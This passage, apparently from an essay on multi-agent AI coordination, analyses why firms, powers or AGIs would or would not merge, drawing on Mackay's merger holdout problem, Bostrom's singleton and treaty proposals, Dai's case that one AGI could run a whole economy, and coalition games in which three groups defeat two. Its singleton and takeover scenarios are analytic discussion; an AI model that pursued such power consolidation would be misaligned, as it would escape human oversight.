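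A contract that takes effect only if every owner signs removes the option of staying independent. But it gives every owner a veto, and Mackay expected each to demand a special premium for signing. If two of the three firms have already signed, the third can ask for almost 0.125, which leaves the others barely better off than without a merger.

Agents that can read each other's programs could avoid having anyone sign last by submitting identical programs, as in Tennenholtz's game. They would still have to agree on the terms beforehand, and that bargaining may be as hard as before.

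The threat not to go ahead must also be believable. The two remaining firms would lose by merging without the third, so their threat to refuse is believable. A and B, however, would each gain 20 by starting the asteroid defence without C, so C has good reason to doubt that they would hold back. They could bind themselves to do nothing unless C joins, but C could win that commitment race by binding itself first to stay out.

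Offers that require everyone to join are also more likely to fail in large groups. Suppose each of 20 AIs has an independent 5% chance of being unable to join, perhaps because its human owners forbid it. The chance that all 20 can join is only about 36%. If the agreement needs only 18 of them, the chance rises to 92%, but then up to two AIs that could have joined can choose to stay out without blocking the agreement.

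Mackay describes another problem that applies directly to Dai's process of repeated combination. If owners expect several rounds of mergers, they will refuse to sell in the first round because they hope for a higher price later. The promoter would like to promise that the first round will be the last, but the owners don't believe this because it gains by buying more firms once it has bought some. A group of self-modifying minds could make a more useful promise by binding itself never to give a latecomer better terms than its first members got. Waiting would then bring no advantage, though a latecomer that already gets 220 by staying outside would still refuse to join.

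### What pushes groups together

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international organisations. He also argues that a singleton could solve problems that independent powers may not be able to, such as arms races and a rush to colonise space that consumes resources everyone could have used.

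The problems on Bostrom's list also tempt parties to stay outside. If two of three powers stop racing to colonise space, the third can take more of it. The treaty that Bostrom considers in *Superintelligence* (2014), for a world that already has several superintelligent systems, creates the same temptation. It would prevent wars and arms races, set the best pace for using the resources of space, and give its members time to vet new AI designs. A power that refused to sign could enjoy some of the peace without accepting the restrictions. The book also treats compliance as a serious difficulty, but perfect enforcement would solve only that part of the problem, because powers could still refuse to sign.

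Bostrom's 2005 paper describes a route to a singleton that avoids this problem. It begins with a moral code whose followers must favour one another over everyone else. Once enough agents follow the code and can check who else does, the rest have a selfish reason to adopt it. In the asteroid example, if A and B could protect only themselves, C would get 100 outside the group and 180 inside, so it would join. The method works for benefits such as trade, which members can deny to outsiders, but not for a general peace or a stable climate.

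A singleton doesn't require everyone to share a utility function. Bostrom notes that its inhabitants could pursue their own goals, as people do in a democracy. Parties might therefore accept a common authority over weapons and space even if they would never agree to rewrite their own utility functions. Some may resist even a common authority, because no other states would be left to respond if it went bad. When one state among many goes bad, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example.

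Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) gives an economic reason for groups to grow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Many industries favour large companies, for instance because they can spread their fixed costs over more sales. Monopolies in different industries can also gain by merging. Suppose one monopolist makes engines and sells them to another that makes cars, and each adds its own mark-up. With the same simple demand as in the three-firm example, they earn 0.1875 together. If they merge, they charge customers a third less and earn 0.25. No outsider has to hold out for a share of this gain, because the two firms were never rivals.

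Companies stop growing at some point because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Dai argued that a company staffed by AGIs that all want what its chief executive wants would avoid almost all the costs of conflicting values, and so could grow much larger, even if its AGIs had no explicit utility functions to combine. Dai saw no reason, based on efficiency alone, why one AGI should not run the whole economy. A country that put all its productive resources under one AGI could then out-compete countries that refused to.

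If Dai is right, the savings from combining could easily exceed the few per cent that make merging worthwhile for the three firms. But the argument is stronger for unity within a country than for unity between countries. If several countries have similar AGIs and all reorganise in this way, none of them gains a lead, and the world has a few highly efficient rivals.

Fear can also bring groups together when a coalition would harm outsiders instead of helping them. Suppose five groups have 20 units each, and any three could defeat the other two and take everything. Each of the winning three would get about 33 units and the outsiders nothing, so every group hurries to join. Once three have joined, they have no reason to admit the others as equals, since an equal split among five would give each only 20. But if a war would destroy 15 of the 100 units, fighting would leave each of the three with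 about 28. They can do better by offering the other two 5 units each to surrender, which leaves 30 for each of the three. All five groups end up united, and this time the early members get the best terms.

Not everyone expects this to end in a single group. In a forum debate about whether one AI project could overtake the rest of the world, one participant predicted two or three coalitions of almost equal strength. The participant observed that the second to tenth most powerful states could together defeat the most powerful one, but usually don't. Another participant expected the winning coalition to look much like today's world economy, because projects that sell their inventions can pay for more research than projects that hoard them.

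If rivalry does leave two groups of similar strength, fear of exclusion no longer gives them a reason to merge, because there is no third group for either to join. Their only reason to merge is the direct gain. For the last two firms, that gain is an eighth of what they already earn, so they do better to stay separate if inspecting each other would cost more than that.
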